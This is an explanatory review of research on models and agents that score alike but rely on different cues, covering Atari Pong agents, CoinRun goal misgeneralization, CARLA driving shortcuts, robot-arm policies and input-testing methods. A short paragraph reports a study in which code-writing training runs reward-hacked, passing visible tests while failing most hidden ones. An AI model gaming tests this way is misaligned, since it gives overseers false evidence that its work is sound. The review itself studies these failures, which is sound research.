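Researchers rarely train a large model several times because each run is expensive (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025). In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) avoided this cost by training 278 small networks of the kind used in language models. The training data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The seed changed only the starting weights and the order of the data, and the final training losses were within 5% of each other.

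In a second round of training, known as fine-tuning, every network learned to give the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each training question, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. On new questions that didn't mix them, the median network scored 0.89, and networks that failed on the mixed questions did as well as those that succeeded. The original loss was also a poor guide to accuracy on mixed questions. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that did best on those questions.

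Yang and Park also tested a suspected cause, which the taxi study did not do. They trained two weak networks to reproduce the internal activity of a strong one, and continued this training while the weak networks learned the new task. The weak networks' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27, but stayed at about 0.07 when they copied the strong network's outputs instead. The seed had therefore changed something in the networks' internal representations, although Yang and Park could not identify which property of them matters.

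Part of this result also held in Pythia, a family of small public language models with ten seeds per size. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, the seeds of one size scored between 0.30 and 0.54 on questions that required combining two facts. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced most of these seeds, concludes that language modelling is largely stable across them, with some exceptions. Both findings can be right, because Yang and Park looked at a narrower ability that fine-tuning had not directly trained.

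On real robots, the effect of the seed is harder to separate from chance. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares four training runs, with different seeds, of SmolVLA, a policy for controlling a robot arm. Their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%, but the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 4% of the time. For another policy, ACT, the differences between seeds were within the range expected by chance. Such small counts need caution because repeating an attempt can change its outcome. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), running the same trained policy twice from the same placements changed the outcome in 40 of 120 cases.

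Some large robot policies score nearly the same across training runs. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports three training runs for each of two policies on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with altered conditions. One policy succeeded on 64.3% to 65.0% of the tasks and the other on 79.5% to 80.4%. These are averages, so a policy's three runs could still fail on different tasks. The runs also probably started from the same pretrained model, and in Yang and Park's experiment the seed of the later training usually mattered much less than the seed of the original training.

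Language models trained in the same way can differ in how much they appear to rely on a factor, and they can also reason similarly while their scores differ. *Why2Speak* measures how much a model's behaviour depends on a chosen factor, relative to control changes. Across three seeds of one training method, the estimate was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the conclusion would have depended on which seed was used. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times and found that accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, although every run reasoned in Greek and at a similar length.

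*hacktrace* (2026) lists ten training runs of a code-writing model with the same settings but different seeds. One run collapsed. The paper classes seven of the others as honest and two as hacking, meaning that those two passed the visible tests far more often than the full set. One of the hacking runs had the best score of all ten on the visible tests, 92%, but passed the full set only 7% of the time.

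## What have high-scoring game agents turned out to rely on?

Researchers often train agents to play Atari games from the screen image alone, and several teams have looked for shortcuts in high-scoring agents. The best-documented case is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The agent moves the right paddle and a short script moves the left. The agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and 21. Trained agents often reach 18 or more.

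### Two ways to find the ball

In Pong, a script moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height, so the two heights nearly match. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation above 0.99 between them. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by looking at either the ball or the opponent's paddle. The researchers suggest that the opponent may be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

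The researchers noticed the shortcut while building agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of the objects on the screen and compute relations between them, such as distances and speeds. They then choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In the Pong position the researchers examined, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

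To test this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots fell to the level of random play. So did ordinary neural networks trained on the screen image, although their saliency maps had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. These networks failed even to catch the ball, which was still visible. A good player might watch the opponent to decide where to aim, but doesn't need to see the opponent to catch the ball.

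The researchers also trained SCoBots with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These agents could play both versions of the game, and they won points with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching. In ordinary Pong they averaged 17.5, against 17.2 for the SCoBots that could see the opponent, and each average had a spread of almost 2 points. The two groups therefore scored practically the same, although only one relied on the opponent's paddle.

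The 2024 paper calls this problem previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested it. That study used a home-made version of Pong with two scripts for the opponent. The first always followed the ball. The second followed the ball only while it approached the opponent and otherwise moved the paddle at random. Agents trained against the first script seemed to generalize poorly, and the paper proposes that they used the opponent's paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position. Learning against the second script was surprisingly hard, which would make sense if the first script's paddle had been helping agents locate the ball.

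### Holding the opponent still

Hiding the opponent removes an object that was present throughout training, so the picture becomes unfamiliar. A gentler test keeps the opponent on the screen but stops it from following the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on many more agents, using a collection of modified Atari games called HackAtari. The collection began with 50 variations of 16 games in *HackAtari* (2024) and had more than 224 variations by 2025.

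The source code of the original games is proprietary, so the researchers can't rewrite the rules. Instead, their program edits the console's working memory while the game runs. For Pong, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The opponent then stands still until the agent hits the ball, which should make the opponent easier to beat.

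The study covered six algorithms that learn from the screen image. DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 learn to estimate the return each action will lead to, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. Most of these agents came from other teams' public repositories. The researchers also tested versions of PPO that receive information about objects instead of the screen image. The table gives the scores of all six algorithms and three of the object-based agents.

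| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with a list of object positions | 19 | −20 |
| PPO with simplified pictures of the objects ("planes") | 19 | 17 |
| SCoBots | 16 | 17 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |
| People with about half an hour's practice | −15 | −12 |

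Five of the six image-based agents went from winning to losing heavily. Someone choosing by the ordinary score would pick i-DQN (19) over IMPALA (9), but i-DQN's score fell to −18. IMPALA's score fell to 6, a drop within the margin of error.

The versions of PPO differ even more. All seven tested score between 16 and 19 in ordinary Pong, but when the opponent stands still, their scores range from −20 to 17. The agent that receives the objects' positions directly scores lowest, so supplying the ball's exact position did not lead the agent to rely on it. The SCoBots here are presumably the kind that never saw the opponent, since the others had failed the earlier test. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because some of the object-based agents had much less training than the image-based one.

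Why IMPALA copes is unclear. Delfosse and colleagues conclude from their results across games that network design matters more than the learning algorithm, and in their main text they describe IMPALA as the only image-based agent with a more complex network. But according to their appendix, PPO also had an IMPALA-style network, and its score still fell to −15. If the appendix is right, network design can't be the whole explanation.

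*JAXtari* (2026), a newer suite of modifiable Atari games, includes both the still opponent and one that moves at random. The random opponent would be a useful addition to these tests because it would keep moving, as the opponent did in training, but its height would not indicate the ball's height.

### Seventeen simplified games

The Pong test was one of 32 changes made to 17 games in the 2025 study. (The paper's text also gives the number as 30, but its list has 32.) Earlier researchers had mostly tested agents on harder versions of their games, where a lower score may only mean that the game is harder. Delfosse and colleagues therefore chose mainly changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the cars stop. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player disappear. In Frostbite, the player jumps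 between ice blocks that normally drift but now line up and stay still. In Space Invaders, the shields are shifted sideways by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice.

The agents had trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames, and did not learn during the test. The researchers ran 30 episodes for each agent and setting and averaged the middle half of the scores, so that a few extreme scores would not dominate the average.

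Every type of agent did worse overall on the changed games. IMPALA held up best among the image-based agents, and its average stayed above the level of expert human players. But it lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also gave to people. Performance here means the agent's score minus the score of random play. In Bowling, one of the ten, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but the score of random play rose from 63 to 90, so the paper's formula gives a loss of about 57%.

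Equal scores again did not predict how agents would handle a change to the game. DQN and i-DQN both scored 32 in Fishing Derby, in which two players compete to catch fish. When the fish near the player swapped places with those near the opponent, i-DQN scored 20 and DQN scored −90. But IMPALA's score in StarGunner rose about fivefold when the flying enemies stayed in place.

For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 160 people online and kept the data of 128. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. The average score rose in 13 of the 15 games. The table shows the scores for seven of the games, first on the original and then on the changed version.

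| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing, player red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
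| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Beginners did much better than the agents at the changed versions of Freeway, Kangaroo and Seaquest, even though the agents had far outscored them in the original Freeway and Kangaroo. The changed games are therefore clearly playable, and many of the drops in the agents' scores must have another cause.

For other games the comparison is weaker. In Boxing, people scored no better than random play before or after the change, so they had no skill for the change to disrupt. In Ms. Pac-Man, their average score fell by about a third, so the new maze hardly counts as a simplification. Each game had only eight or nine players on average, and in more than half of the games the error margins of the scores before and after the change overlap.

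The design also favours the people. They all played the changed version last, when they had the most practice, and unlike the agents, they could keep learning during its 15 minutes. A person who began by relying on the wrong cue could have corrected the mistake within a few rounds, with little effect on the average score. The study therefore shows that people adapt to these changes within minutes, but not that they had relied on the right cues from the start.

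### A wrong goal or a lost skill

When an agent's score collapses, it may have lost the ability to play, or it may still be playing well but towards a different goal. The standard example of the second case is the CoinRun experiment, which Di Langosco and colleagues published in 2022 together with the maze experiment that Ramanauskas and Şimşek later re-examined.

CoinRun is a side-scrolling game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers then put it elsewhere, the trained agents still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin. Sometimes they ran into it by accident, and often they passed it and continued to the end of the level.

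These agents keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. The score alone is not enough to distinguish this from a loss of skill, because an agent that skips the coin and an agent that falls into the first pit both receive nothing. Someone has to watch where the agents go, or at least record how often they reach the end without the coin.

Even then, we can't tell from the experiment which wrong goal the agents had. They might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or moving right whenever they could. Both goals lead to the same behavior in these levels, just as going for the coin and going to the end did in training. The researchers found that varying the coin's position during training made the agents much less likely to miss it.

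*HackAtari* uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for shortcut learning in reinforcement learning generally. The narrower meaning, in which the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, is more useful here, because such an agent may achieve a good deal that nobody wanted, while an agent that has lost its skill mostly fails to achieve anything. It is uncertain whether Pong is a case in this narrower sense, because agents with either failure would lose by about the same score. If the agent moves its paddle smoothly to the height of the motionless opponent, it has kept its skill and is following the wrong paddle. If its paddle jitters, it has lost the skill.

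### Other reasons for a lower score

If an agent's score falls sharply after a single change to the game, the agent depends on what was changed, as long as the fall comes from different behaviour and not from new scoring rules. That doesn't necessarily mean the agent has learned a shortcut, because some dependencies are intended, such as a Freeway agent's dependence on the cars.

In Kangaroo and Seaquest, the change removed something that had earned the agents points. The player in Kangaroo is a mother trying to reach her joey at the top of the screen, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more in total than climbing. Delfosse and colleagues found in 2024 that agents tend to stay there and punch. An agent that has learned to do this will score nothing once the monkeys are gone, even if it behaves exactly as before. It was doing what the reward favoured, not mistaking one cue for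 another. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their SCoBots completed the level. Something similar probably happened in Seaquest, where a submarine can earn points by shooting enemies or rescuing divers. With no enemies left, people scored more than before, presumably by rescuing divers, but PPO and IMPALA scored nothing.

The more general objection is that a changed game may be unlike anything in the network's training, and a network's output on such inputs can be more or less arbitrary. Its score could then collapse even if it had used exactly the cues its designers intended in ordinary play. Simplifying the game doesn't answer this objection, because an easy scene can still differ from those in training. The human scores don't fully answer it either, because people have seen parked cars and know they are harmless, whereas a Freeway agent has been trained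 only on moving cars.

A small visual change can lower an agent's score more than a large one, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of blocks that fills a broad band of the screen. PPO scored 413 with all the blocks turned red, compared with 391 in the original game, but only 4 with just the small paddle and ball turned red. In Space Invaders, moving the shields by a single pixel reduced DQN's score by more than two thirds but did not reduce PPO's. The damage depends on what changes and which agent is playing, as it should if each agent relies on particular features.

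Still, relying on the ball's colour is not much of a shortcut, because an agent has to recognise the ball by some feature, and its colour always identified it correctly in training. The same applies to Boxing, where turning the agent's own boxer red reduced all six image-based agents to roughly random play. That drop may also have occurred because agents of this kind usually see the game in greyscale, where a red boxer that stands out to a person could be close in shade to the ring or the opponent. PPO agents that receive only object outlines, without colour, scored 96 both before and after the change.

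The objection that altered games merely confuse agents is weaker for Pong than for the other games. The SCoBots' decision tree could be read directly, and it used the opponent's paddle. Agents that had never seen the opponent played just as well, so that input isn't necessary. Holding the opponent still ruined most agents' play even though every object remained on the screen. Some doubt remains about the image-based networks, because in training they hardly ever saw a ball approach while the opponent stood still. It would help to compare the vertical positions of the agent's paddle and the motionless opponent's. These should match if the agent relies on the opponent, whereas confusion alone gives no reason to expect a match.

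Freeway is consistent with both readings. With the cars stopped in one arrangement, DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored 0, PPO scored 8 and IMPALA scored 35. With the cars stopped in a second arrangement, PPO scored 39, more than in the original game, while IMPALA fell to 11. No car moves in either arrangement, so PPO's failure in the first must have something to do with where the cars stand, not just with their being stopped.

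The PPO agent may have learned to wait whenever a car is close to the chicken's path. This works as long as every car keeps moving, but it leaves the chicken waiting forever beside a stationary one. The agent would then be taking a shortcut, using a car's nearness as a proxy for its approach. Alternatively, a stationary car in certain positions may produce an input so unlike the training images that the network's response is arbitrary. An experimenter could place one stationary car at various distances from the chicken's path, keep the other lanes moving, and record when the chicken waits. If it waits only when the car is near, and sets off as soon as the same car starts to move away, the shortcut is the better explanation.

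## What happens when driving and robot policies meet conditions that separate the cues?

Engineers often train driving and robot policies by imitation rather than by reward. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, a network learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. Engineers usually score the network by its error on other recordings of the same expert, held out from training. A low error is weak evidence of good driving, because once the policy is in control, its own actions affect which situations it meets next. In those situations, cues that always agreed in the expert's recordings may disagree.

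To show that a hidden dependency matters in practice, a study must establish that the policies scored about the same, that they relied on different cues, and that this difference caused the failure. Few studies of cars and robots establish all three.

### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both copy the recorded driver with little error. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard covered brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only when the light is already on, because it learned to use the light, an effect of braking, as the cue to brake.

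The example is a thought experiment, but made-up numbers can illustrate how small the error could be. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes for two seconds in every minute. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on disagrees with the driver on two of the 600 pictures, an error of 0.3%. The disagreements occur when the driver starts to brake and the light is still off, and when the driver lets go and the light is still on. But when this policy drives, the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on, so the policy never brakes.

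De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in simulation, using three Atari games, a car that has to climb a hill (MountainCar) and a hopping robot (Hopper). They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but some networks also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small digit on the screen. Held-out error was near zero with or without this cue, and in Pong it was lower for the networks that had the cue. When the networks chose the actions, those with the cue needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as those without it, or never earned it.

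The researchers also removed the cue. They trained a network to work with any of its inputs switched off, ran it with different inputs missing, and used the rewards to choose which inputs to keep. In MountainCar and Hopper, this procedure kept the inputs the expert had used, dropped the previous action, and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. In these small simulations, policies with similar held-out errors depended on different inputs, and most of the failure disappeared when the policy no longer depended on the previous action.

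The evidence for driving is weaker. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's recent positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation). The two policies' scores were not equal, since the worse driver had the lower held-out error. The policy may have been continuing its own past motion, but this comparison can't confirm it. That would require altering the recorded positions while the policy drives and checking whether its actions change.

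*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) objects that this account confuses causality with feedback. When a policy relies on a highly predictive input, its small errors can feed back into that input and carry the policy into situations the recordings hardly cover. The paper accepts that imitation would fail even with unlimited data if an unobserved factor influenced both the inputs and the expert. Otherwise, it recommends measuring how far the policy's situations have drifted from the expert's and correcting for that, instead of searching for the true causes. The disagreement is mainly about the remedy, since on either view a policy that brakes only when the light is on is unsafe to deploy.

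Planners for real cars often get their scores from recordings too. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such scores can rank systems differently from tests in which the planner drives. *CausalVAD* (2026) examines one suspected shortcut, reliance on the car's own speed, using nuScenes, a collection of recorded real drives. Setting that speed to zero in the input sharply raised a standard planner's error. The paper's own planner, designed to rely less on speed, was less affected, but its error still rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. Both planners therefore depend on speed, but any good planner would too, and neither planner drove in this test.

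### Steering towards the next target point

In CARLA, a driving simulator, most leading systems receive their route as a series of target points in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The cars usually completed most of a 1.5-kilometre route, even though small steering errors would be expected to build up in systems that learn from fixed recordings of an expert. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, traced this success to a shortcut.

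One version of TransFuser, a typical driving system, was trained with target points, and another with only commands such as "turn right", which contain no information about where the lane is. In towns that neither had trained in, the version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed from them, while the version with commands completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre. Their driving scores were much closer, at 39 and 32, with a spread of 8 or 9 points between training runs. The driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions, and a car that gets further has more opportunities to commit them.

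The researchers then forced cars out of their lane. The paths planned by TransFuser and another system, LAV, bent towards the nearest target point. The expert in the recordings always drives through these points, so steering towards a nearby one brings a straying car back to the middle of the lane. But if the next point lies beyond a bend, steering straight towards it cuts the corner. TransFuser and a third system, TCP, did this at night in an unfamiliar town and drove into the oncoming lane.

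The shortcut mostly helped benchmark scores. On Longest6, a set of 36 routes, earlier systems with target points scored between 33 and 58, while the best public system without them scored 21. Those systems differ in many other ways, but the controlled comparison of route completion also showed a benefit from target points. Choosing by score would favour the shortcut, as in the structural failures described earlier.

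The forced departures are good evidence that these systems depend on target points, but the claim that this dependency made them cut corners rests on selected examples. Jaeger and colleagues also changed the part of the network that turns its view of the surroundings into a plan. The original averages that view into a single summary, which loses the positions of objects. A version that keeps the positions completed 93% of its routes and hit poles and other fixed objects about half as often. Adding training pictures from shifted and rotated cameras cut those collisions by another factor of five, and the driving score reached 49. But better spatial information would help a car whether or not it relied on the shortcut, so the improvement doesn't prove that the shortcut caused the collisions. Moving a target point sideways on an unchanged road would be a more direct test. It would also imitate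 a likely fault outside the simulator, where maps and positioning are less accurate.

Later work on CARLA looks for the source of such shortcuts in the training data. *LEAD* (2025) links the target-point shortcut to an information mismatch in which the expert follows a dense route but the policy that copies it sees only sparse points. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses controlled changes to expose further shortcuts and attributes them to experts whose driving is too predictable.

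### Robot arms that reach for a remembered place

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket". Researchers commonly compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible changes in the starting positions. A VLA would therefore almost always make the same movement whether it relied on an object's name, its appearance or its usual place.

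*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs, changing one condition at a time. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher test from *LIBERO-PRO* that swaps the requested object with another and leaves the instruction unchanged. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the last column from *Seeing Is Not Reaching* and the others from *LIBERO-Plus*.

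| Policy | Standard tasks | Camera changed | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved | Requested object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 9.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 73.2 | 72.3 | – |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 | – |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 7.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 11.2 |

UniVLA and the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera are nearly tied on the standard tasks, but 38 points apart when the layout changes. The two networks differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the table what causes the gap. The camera results are easier to explain, because Fei and colleagues changed only the outside camera, and a policy with a camera on the robot's wrist still had one familiar view. When they blacked out the outside camera, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of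 attempts.

Newer policies perform better under these changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average of 87.8% on *LIBERO-Plus*, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5, a successor to π0. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements remain difficult. But a good result on *LIBERO-Plus* doesn't mean that the arm follows the object. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 85.8% of the *LIBERO-Plus* layout changes but in only 31.7% of the swaps.

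### Removing or replacing the instruction

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by less than 16 percentage points when an instruction was reworded. To test whether this was because it understands language well, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instruction and, separately, asked for a different task that was possible in the same scene.

| Policy | Success with the usual instruction | Success with no instruction | New request: does the new task | New request: does the trained task |
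|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

LIBERO's Object tasks, where each scene has only one task, provide the clearest case of equal scores with different dependencies. With the usual instruction, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.4% and π0.5 scored 98.2%. Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still scored 98.2%, while π0.5 fell to 56.6%. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found the same contrast with unreadable instructions. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97% to 100% and π0.5 scored 62% to 72%.

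The Object tasks don't require language. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on images alone, and that model scored 99.6% on the Object tasks, compared with 98.8% for the full model. On the Goal tasks, where one scene serves ten different tasks, the image-only model scored 9.8%, about what it would score by doing the same task every time. The full model scored 97.4%. Fang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT also scored 10% on Goal without an instruction. That is hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' report that blank instructions seriously reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success only on the Long tasks, which have several steps.

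A policy may depend on receiving some normal sentence without using its content, so blanking the instruction and replacing it measure slightly different things. When *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", π0 averaged only 26%. The new requests in the table are more informative because they are ordinary instructions for possible tasks. OpenVLA-OFT almost never carried them out and usually did the task it had learned for that scene. In individual runs by Zhou and colleagues, policies made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters, and an arm closed its gripper on empty air when the object was missing.

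Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from some of the scenes to see whether it was drawing the arm away. Average success on the new requests rose from 20% to 40%. This supports their explanation, though having one object fewer may also make a scene easier for other reasons.

### What pulls the arm to the old place

When an arm returns to an object's old place after a swap, the policy may have linked that place to the scene or to the object's name. To separate these cues, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the scene's original target. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 moved the arm to where the newly requested object had been in training, even though it was now elsewhere. Policies that fail the swap in the same way can therefore rely on different cues. If the arms were simply failing because the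 scene was unfamiliar, they would be unlikely to go to these places so regularly.

For π0.5, this doesn't fit easily with Fang and colleagues' finding that the policy mostly does the task it was trained to do in that scene. The requests may explain the difference. Many requests in that study named objects that were only in the background during training or didn't appear at all, so the policy may not have learned a location to move to.

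Zhang and colleagues then tested what causes the failure in π0.5. The instruction can affect the arm's movements directly, or through the image, where the object's name helps to locate the object. They blocked each route in turn over 200 episodes with swapped objects. With neither route blocked, the gripper first closed on the requested object in 29 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0. Blocking the direct route raised it to 64 and cut closures at the old place by nearly half. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route had little effect, and the arm reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes.

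This is strong evidence that the direct route causes part of the failure, and it explains why the standard tasks don't reveal the problem. The direct route is not the only cause, since the arm still missed in 136 of the 200 episodes. In a further experiment on the Object tasks, the researchers weakened the direct route and strengthened the one through the image, without retraining the network. Success after swaps rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, so some of the ability to reach moved objects was already in the network. Success on the standard LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

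These robot results all come from simulation, but Fang and colleagues also tested physical robots. They amplified the difference between the movements a policy proposes when given the instruction and those it proposes from the images alone. On average, the robots touched the requested object 9.4 percentage points more often and completed the task 17.2 points more often. The policies had apparently been making too little use of their instructions on physical robots too, but the improvement doesn't identify which cue they had relied on instead.

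## How can an evaluator test and report which inputs an agent uses?

Zhang and colleagues traced part of a robot arm's error by blocking one route through its network and leaving the rest unchanged. An evaluator who can't see inside the network can run a similar test on the agent's inputs by changing one cue at a time and recording what the agent does.

### From a list of cues to two measurements

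1. List the cues that the agent could be using. Start with the intended ones, then add whatever tended to accompany reward in the training data. Déletang and colleagues also begin by putting the agent in a few altered settings, to find out which questions are worth asking.
2. Write down how the agent should respond to each cue, if at all. D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a statement a contract, meaning an explicit claim about behaviour that a test could prove wrong. An example is "the agent turns to the pill's side, whatever the floor is made of".
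3. Set each cue at random and separately from the others, so that no cue predicts another.
4. Record the agent's actions and its return, and compare both with the contract.

The contract should include changes that ought to affect the agent's behavior as well as changes that ought not to. Otherwise an agent that responds to nothing would pass.

To measure the change in actions, put the agent in the same situation twice, with the same history, and change only the cue. Over N situations, the share of changed actions is

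$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i \neq a_i']$$

where aᵢ is the agent's next action with the cue at its usual value, aᵢ′ is its next action with the cue changed, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Comparing two whole episodes step by step would be misleading. After the first different action, the agent is in a different place and has other reasons to act differently.

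An agent that acts partly at random will sometimes disagree with itself even if nothing changes. *ReplayLens* corrects for this by running each condition twice and subtracting the disagreement within conditions from the disagreement between them:

$$D_{\text{corr}} = P(a \neq a') - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(a_1 \neq a_2) + P(a_1' \neq a_2')\right]$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two runs of a condition. An agent that chooses by coin toss in both conditions has a D of about 0.5 but a corrected value of zero on average. With two possible actions, the corrected value in a given situation equals the square of the change in probability. If the cue raises the chance of going left from 50% to 70%, the corrected value is only 0.04, so a weak dependency takes many runs to detect.

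For the second measure, let the agent play on to the end of the episode and compare the expected returns:

$$\Delta J = J(\pi;\, do(X{=}x')) - J(\pi;\, do(X{=}x))$$

Sometimes many of an agent's actions change but its return barely changes. In one *ReplayLens* experiment, a language model chose between four strategies using a memory that held 16 records and dropped the oldest arrivals first. When the same records arrived in a different order, the corrected disagreement was 0.570, but the average score fell only from 0.673 to 0.668. This loss was small, but it was about as large as the memory's entire benefit, since the score with no memory was 0.669.

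A small change in actions can also cause a large change in return. Suppose an agent takes ten steps up a corridor and then turns. A cue that reverses the turn changes one action in eleven and can reduce the return from 1 to 0. The return can also change when the actions don't, because the experimenter has altered the task. For example, removing the monkeys from Kangaroo lowers the score of an agent that keeps punching exactly as before. A change in actions is therefore better evidence of a dependency, while the change in return measures how much the dependency lowers the score in one setting.

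### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

One of the three types of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish is the stratified test, which divides ordinary test data by some feature, such as patients' skin type, and compares the groups' scores. It needs no new data, but it can't separate two cues that always agree, because the data contains no cases where they conflict.

In a shifted test, the evaluator deliberately changes the source of the test data, for instance by adding noise to images or using another camera, and measures the average score. The altered Atari games are an example. A lower average reveals a problem, but if the new source differs in several ways, the average doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

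A contrastive test uses matched sets, each made up of an input and modified copies of it. The evaluator checks whether the output changes as it should within each set. Of the three tests, this one is closest to the definition of a dependency, provided that each copy differs from the original in a single cue.

The types can be combined. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect a reward placed anywhere in a square room and another to collect a reward always placed in the southern quarter. With the reward in the south, both succeeded at least 96% of the time. The researchers then moved the reward around the room and measured success in each quarter. The first agent stayed above 98% everywhere. The second succeeded 99% of the time in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. An evaluator who saw only the second agent's average over the four quarters, about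 61%, could tell that it had a weakness but not in which quarters.

D'Amour and colleagues judge whether a training procedure leaves a dependency to chance by comparing the stress-test results of retrained models whose ordinary scores are nearly equal. They check how widely the results vary, whether the ordinary score predicts them, and whether the differences between models are systematic or just noise.

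Their study of genetic risk scores tests the second point. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a cluster. The team built 1,000 models of eye pressure from different choices of variants and tested them on British and non-British people. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20), so a model's performance in the first group only weakly predicted its performance in the second.

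### Two cues that can replace each other

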